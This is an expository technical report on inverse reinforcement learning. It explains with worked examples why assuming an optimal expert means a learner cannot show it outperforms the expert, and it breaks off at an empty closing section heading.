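# Why inverse reinforcement learning that assumes an optimal expert cannot show how to beat the expert

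## Rewards, policies and what it means to beat an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and together these numbers define what an agent is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, even when it has no special skill.

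A learner that has inferred a reward can then optimize it, perhaps with more computation or time than the expert had. But classical inverse reinforcement learning accepts only rewards under which the expert is already optimal, so it gives no reason to expect that a learner could watch a middling driver, infer what good driving is, and then drive better than that driver. How much this rules out depends on how we define "better" and a few other terms.

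### Where the problem came from

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). As Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) recount in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, he asked which reward function an agent is optimizing, given its behaviour over time in varied circumstances, measurements of the information it receives, and a model of its environment. He offered no algorithm. Kalman had studied a related idea in control theory, "inverse optimality", in 1964. According to the survey, the work that followed, called inverse optimal control, is now hard to distinguish from inverse reinforcement learning.

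Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first methods in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded runs. Ng and Russell defined the task as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior", so the problem statement itself assumed an optimal expert. That assumption has mostly remained, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) still describe it as typical in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

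Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system optimizes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the first use with highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, lane position and many other things, and although Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers, they doubted that they could write down the weights. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, but showing someone how to drive is easier. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known success in which a learner inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, and a remote-controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from them. The survey also lists uses that don't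 involve imitation, such as predicting taxi drivers' routes.

### Return and what determines it

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with all of these except the reward function.

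A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, which many papers call its value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps after the start by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after ten steps counts as about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

Return has a second description that separates the policy from the reward. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as the expected discounted number of times it visits each pair of state and action. Multiply each pair's reward by its discounted visits, add up the products, and the total is the return. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment alone, so two policies that share one have equal returns under every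 possible reward. (Kim and colleagues multiply the visits by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, which changes only the scale.)

A table of rewards for every state and action is usually too large to infer from a few demonstrations. Most of the classical work therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a small number of measurable features. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the list of weights, so that the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s): each feature times its weight, summed. The return of a policy is then

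return(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The second expression substitutes the definition of the reward. The third moves the weights outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are constant, and sums and expectations are linear. The remaining expectation is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. The return is the dot product of the weights and μ(π), so it depends on the policy only through μ(π). This result is exact only if the reward is linear in the chosen features.

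One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region has one feature, which equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. A policy's feature expectations are therefore the discounted time it spends in each region, and its return is the sum of those times weighted by each region's reward.

The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations directly from demonstrations, but the demonstrations don't contain the reward weights. To make the estimate, the learner sums the discounted features along each recorded run and averages over the runs, which requires no knowledge of the reward. Syed and colleagues point out that the choice of features is itself prior knowledge. With one feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure, and the learner knows essentially nothing beforehand about which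 policies are better than others.

Several algorithms in this field return a mixed policy, which means the agent picks one of several ordinary policies at random before the first step and follows it for the whole run. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, the feature expectations of the mixture are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). If the agent picked again at every step, it could reach states that neither policy reaches alone, and this formula would then fail.

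Mixing policies lets a learner reach any point between their feature expectations, but *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) notes that the best mixed policy has exactly the same return as the best ordinary policy. The learner can also do without the coin flip, because Syed and colleagues proved that every mixed policy has an equivalent that acts on the current state alone and has the same return. In each state, the equivalent policy chooses each action in proportion to how often the policies in the mixture take it there, with visits discounted over time and weighted by each policy's share of the mixture.

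### Three routes

A small example illustrates most of the argument. A traveller must choose one of three routes, each scored on two features (time saved and safety). Because the traveller makes only one decision, discounting has no effect, and a route's feature expectations are just its two scores. The true reward, by which the choice should be judged, gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

| Route | Time saved | Safety | True value |
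|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Middle (the expert's choice) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The learner knows the feature scores and sees the expert take the middle route. It does not know the weights.

The expert's shortfall, the gap between the best achievable return and its own, is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Kim and colleagues call this the suboptimality gap, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal. The shortfall depends on the reward. If only time saved counted, the left route would be best and the expert's shortfall would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Under any given reward, the shortfall is the most that another policy can gain over the expert.

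Mixed policies work here as they do in larger problems. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability has feature expectations (0.8, 0.5) and a true value of 0.65, both halfway between those of left and right.

### Recovering a reward and learning a policy

In their survey, Adams and colleagues distinguish inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to recover the expert's reward, from apprenticeship learning, which aims to produce a policy that imitates the expert's. An apprenticeship algorithm may infer a reward along the way or learn a mapping from states to actions directly. The survey describes experiments by Piot and colleagues in which estimating a reward added error when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed, but helped when the reward was simple or the environment's dynamics changed.

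An algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng say that theirs may never find that reward, but they guarantee that the resulting policy earns nearly as much of it as the expert does, because the policy matches the expert's feature expectations. They also assume less about the expert than Ng and Russell did, only that it is trying to optimize the unknown reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

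Closeness between rewards is a poor test of what a learner has achieved, and Arora and Doshi give two reasons. First, rewards that look far apart can be equivalent in practice, because multiplying a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the route example, the routes rank the same under weights of (5, 5) as under (0.5, 0.5). Second, rewards that are nearly equal can have different optimal policies. Under weights of (0.74, 0.26) the right route is best, with 0.726 against 0.718 for the left, while under (0.76, 0.24) the left route is best, with 0.732 against 0.724. A learner that chose the wrong route here would lose only 0.008, but in a long task small errors in the reward accumulate at every step. A better test is the return that a policy collects, though this requires specifying which reward to measure it under.

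Syed and colleagues also distinguish between doing at least as well as the expert under the true reward and finding the best policy under it. They aim for the first and treat the second as unattainable because the true reward is unknown. The first goal allows for improvement on the expert but does not guarantee it.

### Three meanings of "the learner beats the expert"

The weakest claim is that the learner earns a higher return than the expert under the inferred reward, which the learner selected from the demonstrations and then optimized. The learner can check this because it has the inferred weights and an estimate of the expert's feature expectations. The result means little unless the inferred reward is a good proxy for the true one. Suppose the learner selects weights of (1, 0), so that only time counts. It takes the left route and beats the expert by 0.3 under the inferred reward, but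 under the true reward it earns 0.55 to the expert's 0.60.

Beating an expert usually means earning a higher return than the expert under the true reward. Outside experiments, nobody can compute this because the true reward is unknown. In an experiment, researchers can write a reward, hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to score the result. Abbeel and Ng did this in their grid environments, reporting the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. Their expert followed the optimal policy for the hidden reward, so the fraction could not exceed one. The test could show how quickly a learner approaches the expert's performance, but not whether it can do better.

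A learner can also achieve a higher true return by luck. If it picked among the three routes at random, it would take the right one a third of the time and beat the expert by 0.15, without any reason to expect it. The demonstrations bear on whether the learner was justified in saying its policy is better, which is a separate question from whether the policy is better.

To justify a claim that its policy beats the expert, the learner needs evidence that doesn't depend on knowing the true reward. One way to do this is to show that the policy earns a higher return than the expert under every reward the learner still regards as possible, which we call the candidate set. A policy's guaranteed improvement is the smallest value, over the candidate set, of its return minus the expert's. Syed and Schapire build their method around this quantity. They describe a game in which the learner chooses a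 policy to maximize its worst-case return relative to the expert's, while an adversary chooses the reward weights to minimize it.

Suppose the traveller's candidate set held just two sets of weights, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). The right route would beat the expert by 0.15 under (0.5, 0.5) and by 0.10 under (1, 0), so its guaranteed improvement would be 0.10. The left route would beat the expert by 0.3 under (1, 0) but fall short by 0.05 under (0.5, 0.5), so it would guarantee no improvement. The learner could work this out without knowing which weights were true.

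Such a guarantee applies to the true reward only if that reward is in the candidate set, which is a reason to make the set large. But adding a reward to the set can only lower the guaranteed improvement or leave it unchanged. Classical inverse reinforcement learning chooses the set by assuming that the expert is optimal. Its candidate set is the feasible reward set, which contains exactly the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

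## The feasible reward set: the expert is optimal under every consistent reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out exactly which rewards make an expert optimal, then proposed ways to choose among them. Their condition is a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the expert does not take there. It follows in a few lines from the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next. A short argument from this condition shows why inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on an expert assumed to be optimal.

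### Ng and Russell's condition

Take an environment with finitely many states, a reward that depends on the state alone, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Call that action a₁ in every state. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, notes that this loses no generality, because we can renumber the actions. The derivation needs a few symbols:

- R is the column of rewards, one for each state.
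- V is the column of values, where V(s) is the expert's return when it starts in state s.
- P₁ is the transition matrix for a₁. Row s holds the probability of each next state when the agent takes a₁ in s.
- Pₐ is the same matrix for some other action a.
- I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, here greater than 0.

An expert in state s collects R(s) now and, one step later, the discounted value of wherever it lands. For all states together,

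V = R + γP₁V.

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP₁)V = R, so

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. The formula therefore computes return as described earlier, as visits times rewards, for every starting state at once.

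Now suppose the expert takes action a once, in state s, and then goes back to a₁. It collects R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state under a. Because R(s) arrives whichever action the expert takes, it cancels when we compare the two, and the common factor γ drops out as well. What remains, as in the proof by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that the expert's action is at least as good as a in every state exactly when

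P₁V ≥ PₐV,

row by row. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem. The policy that always takes a₁ is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The inequality also means that a policy cannot beat the expert by departing from a₁ many times. If the number of departures is finite, replacing the last one with a₁ does not lower the policy's return. Repeating this back to the first departure gives the expert's policy, so the original policy's return was no higher than the expert's. A policy that keeps departing forever does no better, because rewards after step t contribute at most a constant times γᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows.

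Everything to the left of R depends only on the dynamics and the expert's policy. Each row lists how many more discounted visits each state gets, from the next step onwards, if the expert takes a₁ now instead of a. Multiplying by R turns those extra visits into extra return, which the theorem requires to be at least zero in every row.

In a simple example, a walker can be at home, on the road or at the market. The action "move on" takes the walker from home to the road and from the road to the market, and keeps the walker at the market. The action "go home" leads home from anywhere. The expert always moves on, and γ is 0.9. The expert's discounted visits to home, road and market are (1, 0.9, 8.1) if it starts at home, (0, 1, 9) from the road and (0, 0, 10) from the market.

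At home, moving on puts the walker on the road, while "go home" leaves it where it is. The difference between those two rows of visits is (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the inequality is R(home) ≤ 0.1 R(road) + 0.9 R(market). On the road or at the market, the choice is between the market and home, which gives R(home) + 0.9 R(road) ≤ 1.9 R(market). If the reward per step is 0 at home and −5 on the road, setting out is optimal only if the reward at the market is at least 0.56 per step. The demonstrations set no upper limit, so market rewards of 0.6 and 60 explain the walk equally well.

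### Rewards for actions as well as states

If the reward can also depend on the action, the immediate reward no longer cancels. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) restates the theorem for this case. In every state, taking any action once and then following the expert's policy must be worth no more than following the expert's policy from the start. These inequalities are still linear in the reward, and Choi and Kim call the set of rewards that satisfy them the reward optimality region.

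We can also turn the condition around and use it to build feasible rewards. Metelli and colleagues gave such a construction in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts it to tasks of fixed length. For a discounted task it reads

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Pick any number V(s) for each state. Set the penalty A(s, a) to zero for the actions the expert takes, and to anything from zero upwards for the actions it doesn't take. Under the resulting reward, the expert's return from s is V(s), and any other action costs A(s, a). Every reward that makes the expert optimal in all states has this form.

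The construction works for any list of expert actions. If V(s) is 1/(1 − γ) everywhere and every penalty is 1, the reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action. Under this reward, an expert who drives into every ditch is the only optimal driver. With rewards this flexible, no behaviour could count as evidence against the assumption that the expert is optimal.

Fewer rewards are consistent with the expert if the reward depends only on the state. Suppose there are two rooms, and the expert always stays in the room it starts in, although it could switch. Staying in the left room is optimal only if its reward is at least as high as the right room's, and staying in the right room is optimal only if the opposite is true. The two rooms must therefore have equal rewards, which makes every way of behaving equally good.

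### The expert's place among the possible policies

Ng and Russell's inequalities compare actions state by state. The occupancy measure lets us compare whole policies. Write d(π) for the occupancy measure of a policy π, π_E for the expert's policy, and r for a table of rewards on states and actions. The return of π is r · d(π), so the expert is optimal exactly when

r · (d(π_E) − d(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

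The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, because they are subject only to linear constraints. No state-action pair can have negative visits, and visits to a state must balance arrivals from other states and from the starting distribution. Kim and colleagues identify the rewards that satisfy the inequality as the normal cone of this polytope at the expert's point. If we think of a reward as a direction, a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction. The normal cone consists of the directions in which no policy lies farther out than the expert.

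The occupancy condition and Ng and Russell's condition are equivalent if the expert visits every state. Otherwise the occupancy condition is looser, because it concerns only the return from the start. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that under this condition the expert must act optimally only in the states it visits. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that several earlier definitions of the feasible set were narrower because they assumed an expert policy for every state.

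Suppose the walker starts at the market and never leaves, and the rewards are 0.95 for home, 0 for the road and 1 for the market. Staying at the market earns 10, and no other plan from there does better, so the reward passes the occupancy test. But it fails Ng and Russell's test, because a walker at home would earn 9.5 by staying and only 9.05 by setting out. This report compares returns from the start, so the looser occupancy condition is the relevant one. Everything that follows also holds for the narrower set of rewards that pass Ng and Russell's test.

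Kim and colleagues also put the occupancy condition in a form that a linear programming solver can use. A reward is feasible if there is a table of numbers v(s) such that, first, v(s) is at least the immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state, for every state and action, and second, the expert's return equals the average of v over the starting states. Applying the first property at every step shows that no policy's return can exceed this average. By the second property, the expert's return equals it, so no policy can do better than the expert.

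In the walker example, with rewards of 0, −5 and 1 for home, road and market, the walker's values for these states are 3.6, 4 and 10. Going home from the market would bring 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, which is less than 10, and changing the move in either of the other states wouldn't raise its value either. These values therefore prove that no walker can do better than 3.6 from home under this reward. The expert's values give the same kind of proof for every feasible reward.

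### The routes, and experts that no reward can explain

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, feature expectations can stand in for the occupancy measure. In the route example, with weights w₁ for time saved and w₂ for safety, the traveller's middle route is optimal when it does at least as well as each alternative:

- against the left, 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 0.9w₁ + 0.2w₂, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (4/3)w₂;
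- against the right, 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 0.7w₁ + 0.8w₂, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ −2w₂.

The weights that meet both conditions form a wedge with its point at zero and its edges along (−2, 1) and (−4, −3). Every nonzero pair of weights in the wedge has a negative w₁, so a learner who assumes this traveller is optimal has to conclude that the traveller wants to be slow. At (−1, 0), for instance, the routes are worth −0.9, −0.6 and −0.7, and the middle route is best because it saves the least time.

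The true weights, (0.5, 0.5), can't be in the wedge, because under them the right route beats the middle.

Some behaviour is optimal only if the reward is zero everywhere. Komanduru and Honorio treat each row of Ng and Russell's inequality as a point in space and sort problems by where the origin lies. If the origin is outside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, some reward makes the expert strictly better than every alternative. If it is on the boundary, nonzero rewards can make the expert optimal, but the expert always ties with some alternative. If it is in the interior, no nonzero reward makes the expert optimal.

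When each state has its own free reward, the origin can't lie in the interior, because every row sums to zero and a constant reward therefore always satisfies the constraints. It can when there are only a few features. If a fourth route scores (0.3, 0.5), the middle route lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so for any nonzero weights, one of those three earns more reward than the middle route. A learner restricted to these two features would have to return zero weights or treat the traveller as suboptimal.

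### The argument

The classical case against improvement rests on three premises.

1. The learner takes its inferred reward from the feasible reward set.
2. The learner knows the expert's policy and the environment's dynamics exactly.
3. The learner acts in the same environment as the expert and has the same policies to choose from.

So no policy available to the learner has a higher return than the expert's under the inferred reward, though others may equal it.

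Call the inferred reward r̂. By premise 1, r̂ · d(π) ≤ r̂ · d(π_E) for every policy π in the learner's model of the environment. Under premise 2 the model is exact, so the inequality also holds for the returns that the expert and the other policies would collect in the real environment. By premise 3, the inequality covers whatever policy the learner ends up with.

The expert already achieves the highest possible return under r̂, so no learner can do better under r̂, however capable it is. This holds even for a learner with a faster computer, or one with a year to plan what the expert decided in a second.

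How the learner chooses from the feasible set doesn't matter either. Ng and Russell prefer the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, and other algorithms use other rules, but they all choose a reward in the set. Across the feasible set, therefore, no policy has a guaranteed improvement over the expert above zero, and the expert's own policy already achieves zero.

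Each premise can fail in practice, because experts make mistakes, demonstrations are finite, and learners often have different bodies or surroundings from the expert. This gives reason to doubt that the argument applies to a given case, but the deduction is still valid.

When routes tie under the inferred reward, a learner can follow the classical procedure and still end up with a policy other than the expert's. Suppose the learner selects the weights (−2, 1), on one edge of the wedge. The left route is then worth −1.6, and the middle and right routes are both worth −0.6. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the right route, it beats the expert by 0.15 under the true reward. But it could just as well have selected (−4, −3), on the other edge, where the middle and left routes tie at −4.2. If it then takes the left route, it does 0.05 worse than the expert's middle route under the true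 reward. In both cases, the new route is worth no more than the expert's under the inferred reward.

Away from the edges of the feasible reward set, every action the expert avoids is strictly worse than the ones it takes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the general result that the expert's policy is then the only optimal one. A learner that infers such a reward and solves the environment from scratch therefore gets back the expert's policy.

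This conclusion concerns the inferred reward, which may differ from the true one. If the expert is optimal under the true reward, no policy can do better. If it isn't, a better policy exists, but the true reward lies outside the feasible set, because the learner ruled it out before seeing any demonstrations by assuming that the expert is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a human expert's policy will rarely be optimal, so the second case is the usual one. In both cases, the learner has no reward that favours another policy over the expert's.

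### Averaging over the feasible set

Choosing one reward from so many seems arbitrary, and a natural alternative is to keep them all and weight each by its plausibility. Perhaps a policy that ties with the expert or does slightly worse under each reward could still beat the expert on average.

Every weighted average of feasible rewards is also feasible, because the feasible set is a convex cone. If two rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, so does their sum, since the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also preserves the inequalities.

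The two edges of the route wedge illustrate this. Under weights (−2, 1), the right route ties with the middle one, and under (−4, −3), the left route does. The average of these weights is (−3, −1), which gives the middle route −2.4 and each of the others −2.9. Each of the other routes ties with the expert's under one reward and scores lower under the other, so both score lower under the average.

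The same holds for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward. The proof uses the linearity of return in the reward, which means that a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under their average. If the posterior puts all its probability on feasible rewards, its mean is feasible too, so the expert's policy minimizes the learner's expected loss.

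Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle uncertainty about the reward. "Best-case" methods pick any feasible reward and treat it as the true one, "worst-case" methods minimize the largest possible loss, and "on-average" methods minimize the average loss. The three approaches can recommend different policies in new environments, for which Lazzati and Metelli developed their own on-average method. In the original environment, with no added constraints, the expert's policy loses nothing under any feasible reward. Its best-case, worst-case and average losses are therefore all zero, which makes it optimal under all three approaches.

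Lazzati and Metelli also note that the feasible set is unbounded, so averaging over all of it is meaningless without some limit or weighting. They average over a bounded part, for which they derive an exact formula. They also show that a popular weighting, uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1, is biased because it makes some expert policies likelier than others before any demonstration. The choice of limit and weighting matters when the learner moves to a new environment, but no choice can make another policy beat the expert in the original one.

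The result depends on the posterior staying inside the feasible set, and Ramachandran and Amir's posterior does not. Their learner assumes that the expert may take any action but favors those with higher value, so a reward under which the expert errs keeps some probability. Choi and Kim worked out a small case in which this matters, which has five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other sends it back to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, with γ = 0.9, so the expert does best by always trying to move right.

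The learner sees the optimal action in every state, knows that the three middle rewards are 0, and has to infer only the two end rewards. Choi and Kim centred its prior on the true values, but the posterior mean still fell outside the reward optimality region. In the leftmost state, the best policy for that mean chooses the action that returns to the left end, while the expert tries to move right. With a uniform prior, the policy also differed from the expert's in the second state. The most probable reward, which Choi and Kim recommend using instead of the mean, was inside the region and reproduced the expert's policy.

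The learner in this example improves on the expert under its own mean reward, but it can't have done so under the true reward, because the expert was optimal. A learner can score above the expert under a reward outside the feasible set, but we then need some other reason to trust that reward.

### A standard built from the behaviour it judges

Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes an optimal expert is circular in that the learner infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and then uses that reward to judge the same behaviour. We can check this in the route example by letting the traveller make each of the three choices in turn.

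| Route the expert takes | Weights that the learner accepts | An accepted pair | Implied aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | w₁ ≥ (4/3)w₂ and w₁ ≥ 3w₂ | (1, 0) | To be fast |
| Middle | w₁ ≤ (4/3)w₂ and w₁ ≤ −2w₂ | (−1, 0) | To be slow |
| Right | w₁ ≥ −2w₂ and w₁ ≤ 3w₂ | (0, 1) | To be safe |

Under the true weights (0.5, 0.5), only the traveller on the right route is optimal, since those weights satisfy the conditions in that row and in no other. The traveller on the left route is the worst of the three. Yet the learner finds all three optimal, and the choice of route changes only the aims it attributes to the traveller.

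An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes an optimal expert will always find the expert optimal under the inferred reward, whether the expert is good or bad, so this finding is not evidence of the expert's quality.

The three premises still imply that no policy beats the expert under the inferred reward. But this conclusion follows whatever the expert does, so it can't be evidence that the expert is good. If someone reports that an algorithm searched every policy and found none better than the expert, they are reporting a consequence of premise 1, which they assumed at the start.

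If the expert is optimal, we can still learn something about what the expert wants from the feasible set. For example, if the middle-route traveller is optimal, it puts a negative weight on saving time. Knowing this would help predict the traveller's choice among new routes, and the prediction could turn out wrong. We can't test whether the traveller is optimal using the middle-route demonstrations alone, because the learner has already used them to fit the weights.

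Knowledge from outside the demonstrations can test the assumption that the expert is optimal. Suppose we are confident that no traveller prefers to be slower or less safe, so neither time saved nor safety has a negative weight. The only such weights in the wedge for the middle route are zero on both features, so a traveller who takes that route and cares about either feature cannot be optimal. This tells us something about the quality of the expert, but only because we added a fact about travellers that was not in the demonstrations.

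## Degenerate and near-degenerate rewards

A degenerate reward, such as one that is zero everywhere, makes every policy equally good. Any expert is optimal under it, so it belongs to every feasible reward set. It gives a learner no basis for improving on the expert, or even for imitating it. Nearly degenerate rewards cause similar problems in practice, because tiny errors can determine which policy looks best.

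### Constant rewards fit every expert

If the reward is the same number c at every step, every policy's return is c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so every policy, including the expert's, is optimal.

The constant has to apply to every step, including any after the task ends. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and 0 from then on, is not constant. It favours policies that reach the goal sooner.

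Observing the expert in more environments cannot rule out constant rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner who can observe the same expert in a series of environments that the learner chooses. Each new environment adds inequalities that can eliminate some rewards, but constant rewards satisfy all of them.

Behaviour alone can therefore never refute the assumption that the expert is optimal. We could rule out constant rewards by assuming that the expert cares about something. This changes little when rewards can depend on actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every deterministic policy is then the only optimal policy for some reward. When rewards depend only on the state or on a few features, ruling out constants can leave no reward that makes the expert optimal, as with the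 expert who stays in whichever of two rooms it starts in. That behaviour would show that the two assumptions can't both be true, but a learner could still assume that the expert is optimal and drop the assumption that it cares about something.

Conversely, Amin and Singh point out that an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a definite aim. An algorithm that always recognized indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that have aims. So Amin and Singh require an algorithm to identify the expert's reward only when that reward isn't constant.

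A learner can end up with a constant reward by accident. Parr notes that Ng and Russell's inequalities alone form a linear program without an objective, and that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for any expert. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward but still allows an equal reward for every pair, which a solver may return depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

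The policy the learner then computes also depends on a tie-breaking rule. Suppose the learner in the route example infers weights of (0, 0), and its planning program keeps the first of several equal options. If the program lists the routes from left to right, it takes the left route, which is worth 0.05 less than the expert's under the true reward. If it lists them from right to left, it takes the right route, which is worth 0.15 more. Neither choice depends on which route the expert took.

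### Rewards that are almost constant

Suppose now that the reward differs from a constant c by at most η in every state. At each step the agent collects at least c − η and at most c + η, so for every policy π,

(c − η)/(1 − γ) ≤ return(π) ≤ (c + η)/(1 − γ).

The returns of any two policies therefore differ by at most 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and η = 0.001, every return is about 100, and no two differ by more than 0.2.

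Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use the same reasoning to bound the effect of errors in an inferred reward. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most e in every state, the difference between two policies' returns can be wrong by up to 2e/(1 − γ). The limit on the difference itself has the same form, so once e is as large as η, errors can cancel any difference between policies.

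Suppose that in the walker example, with γ = 0.9, the learner infers rewards of 1 for being at home, 1 for being on the road and 1.001 for being at the market. These rewards are feasible, and they all lie within 0.0005 of 1.0005, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 0.01. Starting from home, the expert's walk to the market earns 10.0081, while staying at home earns 10.

If the learner overestimates the reward at home by 0.001, the walk earns 10.0091 and staying at home earns 10.01. This error of 0.1% makes staying at home the best policy, and it appears to beat the expert by 0.0009. If the true rewards are 0, −5 and 1, the walk earns 3.6 and staying at home earns 0.

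Errors of this size can come from limited demonstrations, a solver's numerical tolerance or a neural network's imperfect fit. They would hardly matter if the learner had inferred a reward of 2 at the market and 1 elsewhere, because the walk would then lead by 8.1.

Multiplying the almost constant rewards by 1,000 wouldn't help, because it would multiply the errors too. The result depends on how large the differences between policies are compared with the errors. With no errors, the rewards (1, 1, 1.001) would lead the learner to the right policy.

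### Ambiguity that does no harm

The feasible set also contains many rewards that differ only in ways that don't matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity about a reward as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use.

Rescaling passes this test when the reward is used to find an optimal policy. If we multiply a reward by a positive number α and add a constant b, each policy's return becomes α times its old return plus b/(1 − γ), so the policies keep their order. Amin and Singh prove that the optimal policies stay the same in every environment with the same states. They compare the change to measuring money in cents instead of dollars.

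They also put rewards in a standard form by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In this form, the walker's rewards of (1, 1, 1.001) become (0, 0, 1), which clearly favour the market. But with the error of 0.001 at home, the learner has (1.001, 1, 1.001), which becomes (1, 0, 1). Rescaling doesn't harm an exact reward, but it can't recover information lost to errors.

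We can't divide a constant reward by its range, which is zero, so Amin and Singh represent all constant rewards by zero. They treat constant rewards, like rescaling, as an ambiguity that no experiment can remove and that is in some ways superficial. But the difference matters to a learner choosing a policy, because rescaling the true reward leaves the best policies unchanged, while replacing it with a constant makes every policy optimal.

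Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policies. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a run that starts in s₀, the additions come to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the first term, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the differences between returns don't change.

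For the walker with rewards of 0, −5 and 1, set Φ to −5 on the road and 0 elsewhere. The reward for setting out from home is now −4.5, and the reward for being on the road is 0. The walk is still worth −4.5 + 8.1 = 3.6. The two rewards describe the same preferences and differ only in when the walker receives the penalty for the road.

Shaping can also disguise a degenerate reward. If the original reward is zero everywhere, and Φ is 10 on the road and 0 elsewhere, then setting out from home gives a reward of 9. Leaving the road one step later gives −10, which is discounted to −9. The rewards range from −10 to 9, yet every policy that starts from home has a return of exactly zero. Checking whether a reward varies therefore doesn't show whether it is degenerate, so a learner has to compare the returns of different policies.

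### Choosing the reward with the largest gap

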